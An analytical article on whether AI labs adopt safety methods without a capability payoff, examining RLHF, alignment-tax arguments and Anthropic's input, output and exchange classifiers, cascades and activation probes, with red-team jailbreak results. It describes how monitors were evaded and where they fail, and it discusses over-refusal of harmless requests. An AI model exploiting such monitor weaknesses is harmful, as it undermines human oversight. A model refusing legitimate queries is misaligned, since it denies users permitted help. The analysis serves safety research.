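# Safety methods AI labs adopted without a capability payoff

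## The claim that labs adopt safety methods only when they also improve the model

AI developers have a growing number of methods for keeping language models from producing dangerous or unwanted output. Large labs use some of these methods routinely, while others work in published experiments but, as far as outsiders can tell, are not used beyond them. Absorption is the process by which a safety method becomes a standard part of how labs train or serve their models.

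A popular explanation is that labs choose safety methods for commercial reasons, adopting only those with a capability payoff, meaning that the method itself improves what the model can do for its users. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed RLHF as alignment work, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, and it spread because users preferred the result.

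Other methods challenge this explanation because they are meant to make a model do less. Safety classifiers flag dangerous requests or answers. Circuit breakers train a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce something harmful. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks found against it. Unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model, and data filtering keeps the model from learning it in the first place. There is strong public evidence that frontier labs use classifiers, but much less for some of the other methods.

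### How a developer builds and serves a model

The developer first pretrains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). Pretraining adjusts these numbers until the network is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. It has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of skill, but it continues text rather than trying to help anyone. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a comic example, picked for effect, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it continued with a mock-mystical dialogue about the flavour of smelly feet.

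In post-training, the developer trains the same network further on much less data, such as written examples of good answers and people's comparisons between answers. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's international scientific assessment of AI.

The developer then serves the model from its own machines or a cloud provider's, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Because users never have the weights, the developer can put other software between them and the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, however, and run it without the filters the developer intended.

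Developers can add safeguards at each of these stages. Before pretraining, they can remove hazardous documents from the training text. Ouyang and colleagues describe an early attempt by Ngo and colleagues in 2021, in which models trained on filtered text produced less harmful text but were slightly worse at modelling language. During post-training, developers can teach the model to refuse, train it against attacks, install circuit breakers or try to erase particular knowledge. At serving time, classifiers can check requests and answers, and staff can later search the logs for misuse. Developers increasingly combine these safeguards so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system, a strategy that the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

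The stage at which a developer applies a safeguard affects who bears the burden and when. Filtering training data is a one-off job, but it is hard to reverse because putting the documents back means more training. A classifier uses compute on every request, but the developer can loosen it quickly. In post-training, safety and capability work share data, code and often people, so a safety method used there, such as RLHF, has the best chance of making the model more useful by accident.

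### Human feedback, the standard example

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) is a first-hand account of how RLHF originated. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Most machine-learning researchers he had talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. He wanted to show otherwise, partly because more ambitious alignment schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same techniques. The early demonstrations used simulated robots and Atari games. A language-model prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started the team that finished the first language-model project in 2019. Christiano's follow-up brought the technique close to production quality, and a group that Ryan Lowe came to lead put it to commercial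 use.

The result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained in three steps. First, they hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people would like better. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

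Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which also has 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The two main training runs behind the largest InstructGPT used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of GPT-3's 3,640. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second.) InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation, but the team reversed most of these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the last step of training. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote, and they presented RLHF as a low-tax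 technique.

Very little of this concerned danger. InstructGPT usually followed instructions, even harmful ones, and when prompted to be as biased as possible it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. OpenAI left refusal to later work. The contractors chiefly rewarded the model for following instructions, so InstructGPT is good evidence that labs will adopt a method for making models obedient, but weaker evidence about methods for making them refuse.

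Researchers at Anthropic, a rival lab, also trained for harmlessness. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that small models did much worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on language tasks without worked examples in the prompt and no worse on tasks with them. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming. The same paper measured a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, which was weaker in larger models but still present. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the typical symptom as an "evasion problem", in which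 models give harmless but less helpful answers after RLHF.

How much the market really cared about RLHF is itself in dispute. Christiano doubted that it mattered much to revenue at the start of 2023, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He put the success of ChatGPT down to the conversational format, the ease of access and a public that hadn't noticed how far language models had come. Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Part of his reasoning was that RLHF made it easier to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he took to be the biggest problem with earlier attempts. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, began behaving badly in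 public a little later, Habryka called it "economically unviable" and took it as evidence for his side. (That inference leaned on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF.)

If Habryka is right, some of RLHF's commercial value was release value rather than capability in the ordinary sense. Release value is what a developer gains when a safeguard lets it release a model it would otherwise hold back. A company can release a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it but may have to withdraw one that does, even if both write code equally well. Release value complicates the use of RLHF as the standard example, and it matters more for methods with no capability payoff.

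### What a safety method costs

The usual term for what developers give up to make an AI system safe is "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces it to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. Developers have no reason to deploy the unaligned version if there is no tax, but a maximal tax makes the aligned version useless, so they must choose between an unaligned system and none. For everything in between, Christiano's two remedies are to find developers willing to accept the tax and to do research that reduces it.

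In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment work, including researchers, computation and human labellers. His rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost, much more than the share of computation alone would suggest. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment adds before a model can be released. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, and Leike estimated that by the time he wrote, existing data and code would let it produce a pretty good model in three.

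Benchmark scores are a clumsy measure of a performance tax, so Leike proposed measuring it in inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Suppose alignment lowers a model's performance on some task from Z to Z′. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to reach Z again, the tax is T%. One way to reach Z is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. By his own definition it should be 30%, since the average task then takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much compute as before.

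His argument about markets runs as follows. Several companies sell access to language models of roughly equal ability. One of them aligns its model more thoroughly and loses some performance on a task. Customers who care about that task can move to a competitor, and for a model behind an API moving is easy. Even a 10% performance tax might then be prohibitive. A monopolist would feel some of the same pull, because weaker models are worth less to customers and each month of delay is a month without sales. The way out, in a market like this, is for someone to enforce alignment standards on every competitor. (Leike's illustration was OpenAI's cautious DALL·E 2 image generator against less restricted rivals, and he warned that it showed only a correlation.)

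The argument depends on there being a market for the model. Leike thought labs could tolerate much higher performance taxes on models they use for their own alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new system's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of that budget.

Leike's percentage measure also suits some safeguards better than others. Filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use extra computation on the requests they check, which is easy to express as a percentage. False positives, the harmless requests that a filter blocks, can't be expressed this way. If a classifier blocks a chemistry student's homework question, sampling the model again won't help her, because the model could already answer it and the safeguard prevented it from doing so. Leike noted that the human preference for InstructGPT did not account for content restrictions,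 which might add their own performance tax by refusing legitimate uses.

### Can the tax be negative?

If RLHF makes a model both safer and better, it has a negative alignment tax. In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and colleagues at AE Studio argued that the commercial drive towards more capable AI is so strong that a safety method does best when it serves the same drive. If a method removed the danger and also improved the model, they argued, every developer would need it to compete. They gave RLHF as a modest existing example, because the leading labs had all adopted it to some degree, "likely not out of a heartfelt concern" about catastrophe, and GPT-4 was both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model. AE Studio's research strategy is to look for more such methods, and its group has about 15 full-time staff, according to *The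 "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a directory of safety research.

Readers objected on several grounds. The objection most relevant to absorption is about what exactly has the negative tax. A commenter pointed out that RLHF optimises for whatever raters are told to prefer. If they were told to ignore harmlessness and reward only helpfulness, capability would hardly suffer and would probably improve. On this view, RLHF is one technique with two uses. Training for helpfulness raises the model's value, training for harmlessness lowers it a little, and the net effect is positive only because the first effect is so large. Berg and colleagues replied that some techniques can serve either purpose while others inherently improve both, and that RLHF is of the second kind. The commenter seems to have the stronger case. InstructGPT got nearly all of its appeal with almost no training to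 refuse, and Anthropic found that the two aims conflicted when it trained for both.

Another commenter pointed to opportunity cost. A lab that spends a million dollars on alignment and gets a slightly better model has still paid a tax if the same money would have bought a bigger improvement elsewhere. The authors replied that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to get certain capabilities. That looks true for InstructGPT, since contractors preferred it to a base model more than 100 times its size, but it has to be shown case by case.

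Critics also argued that even if alignment work improves today's products on average, a safe version of some future, transformative AI could still be harder to build than a dangerous one, and that an agent that must serve someone else's goals will, in the limit, be worse at achieving its own. Rosenblatt answered that the designer should make other people's interests part of the agent's goals. Another critic held that RLHF makes the real problem worse by hiding failures that researchers would otherwise notice. The authors called this empirically false for current models, saying that without RLHF they would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax.

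That last reply relies on a different kind of benefit. When RLHF leads a model to refuse to explain anthrax production, the refusal benefits everyone except the user who asked. It benefits the developer insofar as the developer would otherwise face a scandal, a lawsuit or a decision not to release the model. A "tax" expressed as a single positive or negative number doesn't show who benefits.

### A ledger for adoption decisions

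A bookkeeping device helps to keep the different benefits apart. Suppose that a lab adopts a safety method when

capability payoff + release value + outside pressure > cost.

Cost covers Leike's three taxes. Outside pressure covers the reasons to adopt the method that come from laws, courts, customers and public criticism. Nobody can assign actual values to these terms, and the inequality is meant for sorting evidence, not predicting outcomes.

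The idea of weighing pressure against difficulty comes from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It proposed that labs will build aligned models if the pressure to use sufficiently reliable techniques exceeds the inconvenience of using them. Inconvenience includes more than money and lost performance. A technique might need unfamiliar software, as in the comment's hypothetical example of a safe AI that developers could write only in Haskell, a programming language with few machine-learning tools. It might also have many components, require an independent internal team whose warnings managers take seriously, or involve work that researchers dislike, such as dealing with human labellers. A lab could pass over a perfectly competitive method for reasons like these, so they all belong in the cost entry.

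The comment's list of pressures starts with the company's own leaders and employees. None of the ledger's categories fits them well. The closest is outside pressure, if "outside" means outside the profit calculation rather than outside the company.

The capability payoff of RLHF was probably enough to justify adopting it, and release value and pressure hardly mattered to the decision. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents has no capability payoff, and a negative one once it also blocks some harmless questions. If a lab runs one anyway, it must be because the classifier helps it release the model or because the lab is under pressure. But one can explain any adoption in hindsight by supposing that the pressure was high enough, so a proposed reason should count only when there is separate evidence for it, such as a policy published before the decision, a legal duty with a date,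 or a launch that waited for the safeguard.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that labs adopt only the safety methods that also improve the model can mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

The strict version of the claim is that a method does not become standard unless it also makes the model more capable. A clear counterexample would be a method in routine use at more than one leading lab, documented by the labs or by outside testers, with measurements showing that it does not make the model more useful. A research paper from a lab's staff would not be enough, since labs publish many methods they never ship. Methods that developers combine with other post-training are poor test cases because outsiders cannot isolate their effects. An unused method with no capability payoff does little to support the strict version, since labs may have rejected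 it because it didn't work.

A weaker version of the claim is that a capability payoff makes adoption faster and wider, while methods without one spread slowly, partially, or only among the more cautious developers. No single counterexample can refute this version. A method without a payoff that spread as far and as fast as RLHF would count against it, as would a string of methods with a clear payoff that labs ignored. RLHF is an easier benchmark to match than its reputation suggests, because it spread slowly at first. About five years passed between the first published demonstration in 2017 and InstructGPT. In early 2023, Habryka said that no capabilities-focused lab other than OpenAI had its own RLHF pipeline, setting aside Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. By September 2024, Berg and colleagues described RLHF as universal among the major labs.

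The broadest version of the claim is that labs adopt safety methods only when they get some benefit, whether that is a better model, permission to release it, avoiding a fine or keeping a customer. Testing this requires deciding in advance what counts as a benefit. If the satisfaction of leaders and staff who believe in the method counts, no evidence could weigh against the claim. If it doesn't, the evidence against the claim would be a lab that keeps paying for a safeguard that loses it customers, that its rivals have dropped, and that no law or contract requires. Even then, a defender could say the lab was trying to build a reputation, and ruling that out would take internal documents or a long, expensive period of caution that brought the lab no reward.

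## How input and output classifiers work and what they cost to run

Safety classifiers are the most promising counterexample to the strict claim. Anthropic has published measurements of two generations of its classifiers, and OpenAI has described the design of its own, so outsiders can check much of how they work and what they cost to run.

### Moderation classifiers and guard models

Platforms such as YouTube and Reddit already had systems for moderating posts when OpenAI built a moderation classifier for language models. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) gives two main reasons for building it. A company that provides a model may want assurance that the model won't produce content that violates company policy, and customers who build products on the model may want to protect their brands. The classifier scores text in eight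 categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus the most severe forms of the first three. OpenAI made it available to outside developers through its API.

Training examples were hard to find. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so labellers would have to read nearly 600,000 random prompts to find 100 hateful threats. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps to choose what people label next. Labellers received a mix of random prompts, prompts with high scores, and prompts with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. For rare categories, this found up to 22 times more undesired text than random sampling. The team also used GPT-3 to write examples where real ones were scarce.

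An early version of the classifier produced false positives, such as labeling the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To teach the classifier that neither an insult nor the mention of a group is hateful by itself, the team wrote templates of insulting sentences and filled in the subject with either a group of people or an object such as a blanket. Adding 69,000 such examples raised the classifier's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

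In December 2023, Meta released a classifier designed for chatbots. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that existing moderation tools didn't distinguish a user's request from a model's answer, enforced one fixed policy, and ran on small networks. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model to do the classifying instead. Its prompt contains a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's side or the model's. The first token it produces is "safe" or "unsafe", and that token's probability is the score. Because the categories are in the prompt, a developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

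Llama Guard took little labelled data and computing power to train. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and training on three quarters of them took 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs. Meta built it on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, partly to keep running costs down, and released the weights.

### Constitutional Classifiers, step by step

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a narrower target than either of these systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should stop, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. Making a CBRN weapon takes many steps, and a novice usually can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A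 jailbreak that works on only one question is therefore of limited use to a novice, while a universal jailbreak effectively gives them a model with no safeguards in that domain.

The team starts by writing a constitution, a plain-English list of what is allowed and forbidden. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining and producing restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes school chemistry, common medications, cooking and dozens of other subjects. Classifiers trained without a permitted list block too much harmless content.

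Next, the team turns the constitution into training data. A helpful-only model, which Anthropic trained to follow requests but not to refuse them, writes questions in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The team creates more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and it has a language model invent further attacks. It also adds harmless questions written by contractors. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the constitution and generate new data instead of having people label thousands of examples.

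The team then trains two classifiers on this data, both of them fine-tuned language models. The input classifier evaluates what the user has sent. The output classifier's task is harder because a chat product shows an answer while the model is still writing it. At every token, a small extra layer estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far. If that probability rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

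The system can't retract text that the user has already seen, so one high score from the output classifier is enough to stop an answer. Early in training, the score at each token counts separately, which keeps learning stable. Training then shifts gradually towards counting the highest score so far, which matches how the classifier works in use. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the classifier stopped about 1.2% of them only after harmful information had appeared.

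The last choice is where to set the thresholds. Lower thresholds catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests, such as homework questions. The team tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Because developers partly choose a classifier's false-positive rate, that rate means little without the share of attacks caught at the same thresholds.

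### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype tuned for robustness above everything else. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Its central estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks. The more commonly quoted figure, over 3,000 hours, is the bottom of the 90% confidence interval. None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across all their submissions combined.

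The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which Sharma and colleagues call impractical.

Sharma and colleagues use a toy model to suggest how much partial protection might help. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, and a novice with an unguarded model succeeds at each with probability 0.95. With the guarded model, an attacker as good as the best participant gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the other 40%, where the chance of success drops to 0.5. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000. The median in the paper's simulation is 100,000. These large factors depend on assuming that the steps are independent and that the novice can't recover from a mistake. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers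 could often ask again.

Anthropic then built a version for practical use. It trained the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were guarding, lengthened the permitted list and reset the thresholds. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The post also describes a week-long public demonstration in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight questions, none before the sixth day, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

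### What the 23.7% and the 0.38% measure

The version for practical use came with two headline costs, 23.7% more inference compute and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals.

The compute figure is an estimate based on Anthropic's API prices. In a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, the team found an average of about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens. It then divided the price of running the classifiers on an exchange of that size by the price of running the guarded model on it. The input classifier processes 97% of the tokens the two classifiers handle, so nearly all the overhead comes from checking input.

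The percentage also depends on how much the model itself costs to run. If the model cost twice as much, the percentage increase from the same two classifiers would be about half as large.

The refusal figure comes from a test on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The system with classifiers refused 19 more of them than the system without, a difference of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's post. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When the team used the improved method with the prototype's broader CBRN constitution, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times as high. The rate was higher still for chemistry questions.

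Of the options the team tested, a specially trained classifier was the cheapest to run. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the classifying cost more and led to more refusals in all three versions the team tried. In a separate experiment, larger classifiers caught more attacks, so a lab can get more protection by using more compute.

These costs were still mostly hypothetical in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training alone as their baseline, which they described as the most common deployment at the time.

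### The 2026 redesign

A year later Anthropic published a successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that compute overhead and refusals had made the earlier system less practical to deploy. Further testing had also shown a weakness in its output classifier, which scored an answer without the question that led to it. Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question.

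Their solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the user's message and then keeps scoring the answer as it grows, always together with the conversation so far. The team found that its existing input classifier could do this without special training. To compare designs, the team counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the previous generation and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate roughly halved. But a larger model now checked the answers, and the safeguard used 50% more compute.

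To reduce the compute required, the team built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, traces cascades to 2001 research on finding objects in images, where a simple test could quickly discard most of the candidates. Frequent false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each one only causes a second check.

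Anthropic's cascade runs a light classifier on every exchange and passes roughly 10% of traffic to a heavy one. The light classifier uses about a third as much compute as the heavy one. If the heavy classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units, 77% of it for the light classifier. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from replacing the heavy classifier with an updated one, which had already cut compute to a third before the cascade was added.

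With the cheap classifier now responsible for most of the bill, the obvious next step was to find an even cheaper one.

### Linear probes

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model needs these numbers to choose the next token and normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe uses them a second time. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

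pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number z to a number between 0 and 1. The input to σ, zₜ = w · aₜ + b, is called the logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and a positive logit means that harm is more likely than not.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

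A simple probe of this kind is jumpy, however. A single odd token can push the score over the threshold and end a harmless answer. The team therefore smoothed the logits during training by averaging them over 16 tokens:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In use, the system keeps a running average in which older tokens gradually fade, because that requires storing only one number.

The training labels caused another difficulty. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same innocent paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared paragraph, even though nothing in it is harmful. The team's solution was to weight the tokens unequally:

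loss = Σₜ vₜ · ℓ(y, σ(sₜ)), where vₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The usual penalty for a wrong prediction, ℓ, is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The weights vₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's score is highest. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get.

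For example, suppose the smoothed logits at three points in an exchange are −4, −4 and 3, so the probe gives a low probability of harm at the first two points and a high one at the last. The last point gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06. An equal average over the three points would give 2.7 and penalize the probe for correctly scoring the beginning as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 3.0 because almost all the weight falls on the false alarm, which is sensible when one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

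The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work it had not used to train any classifier. With activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier that the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did flag harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, apparently because they tended to make different mistakes. (The team chose the mixing weights on the same data that it used to measure success, which flatters the combination slightly, although equal weights did almost as well.)

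The final system runs the probe on all traffic. When the probe's score is high enough, the Haiku classifier also scores the exchange, and the decision depends on 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. According to the paper, this system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other researchers are looking for cheaper ways to monitor models. *Speculative Probing* (2026) notes that a separate classifier model significantly raises the cost of inference, and proposes instead reusing the extra layers that some models have for drafting several tokens ahead. On multilingual prompts, its probes matched or beat dedicated safety classifiers with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) observes that earlier studies varied only a few factors on a fixed set of models, which makes it hard to predict how well a probe will work on a larger model.

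A probe depends on the internals of one model, so a developer may need a new probe whenever it updates the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier work had not systematically tested whether an old probe stays reliable after routine changes, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to serve. A separate classifier that checks only text is easier to reuse after an update.

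### Comparing the designs

Cunningham and colleagues measured all their designs on the same three scales. To represent the previous generation, they used their own version of the 2025 design, with an input classifier and a smaller output classifier.

| Design | Compute cost (previous generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Vulnerabilities found / queries |
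|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 13 / 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 5 / 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 1 / 198,000 |

The reduction in compute is the best supported of these results. The 40-fold figure in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, the design that uses the most compute. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold.

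The reported drop in refusals compares two different measures. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the successor, describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged for refusal. That share was measured during a month of shadow deployment from December 2025, in which the system ran on live traffic and logged its decisions without affecting users. The post calls the flagged queries harmless, but some may have warranted refusal. The paper's own figure for the previous generation is 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Adding the probe in the final system brought the last round of savings but also slightly more refusals.

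The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. If testers had found one more vulnerability in the final system, its rate would have been 0.0101 per thousand queries, worse than the exchange classifier's and the cascade's. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none, assuming each query is an independent try. The designs guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. The final system is probably more robust than the 2025 design, but these data aren't enough to rank the three newer designs.

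No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but that doesn't rule one out. Testers in Anthropic's reward programme also didn't find a jailbreak that made the cascade answer every question in full detail, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and considerable effort.

### The cost for a service with a million queries a day

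Imagine a service that receives one million harmless queries a day and spends $1 million on running its main model over some period.

The 2025 system's classifiers add $237,000 to the bill, and the service refuses 3,800 more harmless queries each day. With the broader CBRN constitution, which has a false-positive rate of 1.74%, it would refuse 17,400 harmless queries a day.

In its post, Anthropic estimates that the 2026 system would add roughly 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4's traffic. At that rate, the service would pay an extra $10,000. It would refuse at most about 500 harmless queries a day, assuming that every flag in the shadow deployment was a mistake. The probe would send around 55,000 queries a day to the Haiku classifier, and more than 99% of those would go through.

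| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spending per $1 million of inference | $237,000 | about $10,000 |
| Harmless queries refused per million | 3,800 (extra refusals) | up to 500 (all flags) |

The two spending figures are for different models, and the overhead looks smaller as a percentage because Opus 4 is more expensive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rough cross-check still supports the 1% figure. The final system costs 3.5% as much as the previous generation, and 3.5% of $237,000 is about $8,300. The refusal figures are less comparable, for the reasons given above. If we use the paper's own rate for the previous generation, refusals fall from 730 to 500.

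Leike, an author of both Anthropic papers, thought an overhead of 10% might already be prohibitive. By that standard, the 2025 system's 24% compute overhead would be hard to sustain, while the 2026 system's would be easy. Refusals are a separate drawback, and they probably aren't spread evenly across topics. If 1% of the million queries were about biology or chemistry and all 500 refusals fell on them, one in 20 of those queries would be refused.

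Developing the classifiers also costs money. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first red-teaming programme and $55,000 after the public demonstration, and the 2025 paper alone has more than 40 authors. But these are one-off costs, which a company with a large inference bill can spread over a very large number of queries.

### Do classifiers improve the model's answers?

These systems don't improve the model's answers. A separate classifier leaves the main model's weights unchanged, and a probe reads the activations without changing them, so any answer the system lets through is the one the model would have written anyway. The capability payoff is therefore zero at best, and false positives make it slightly negative.

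The 2026 improvements don't change this. The new system refuses users less often than the 2025 one, but they are still no better off than they would be with no classifier. Most of the engineering in the successor went into making the safeguard cheaper, which is Christiano's second remedy for an alignment tax. This suggests that cost mattered a great deal to Anthropic's deployment decisions, even though the safeguard had no capability payoff.

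The strongest case for a benefit to customers comes from the early moderation work. Markov and colleagues expected a classifier to make some sensitive uses possible, such as educational products, and to reduce the risk to customers' brands. A school may well prefer a moderated chatbot because it leaves out certain answers, but the remaining answers are no better than before. This benefit belongs with release value and pressure from customers, and it is one reason to doubt that classifiers needed a capability payoff to spread. Brand protection is a much weaker motive for a filter on nerve-agent questions, which few customers will ever encounter. Sharma and colleagues instead described their work on that kind of filter as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety framework.

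Cunningham and colleagues suggest that classifier signals could one day feed directly into how a model chooses its words. They present even this as a way to strengthen robustness.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also uses a cascade, which it described in the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.) When OpenAI released the agent in July 2025, it treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

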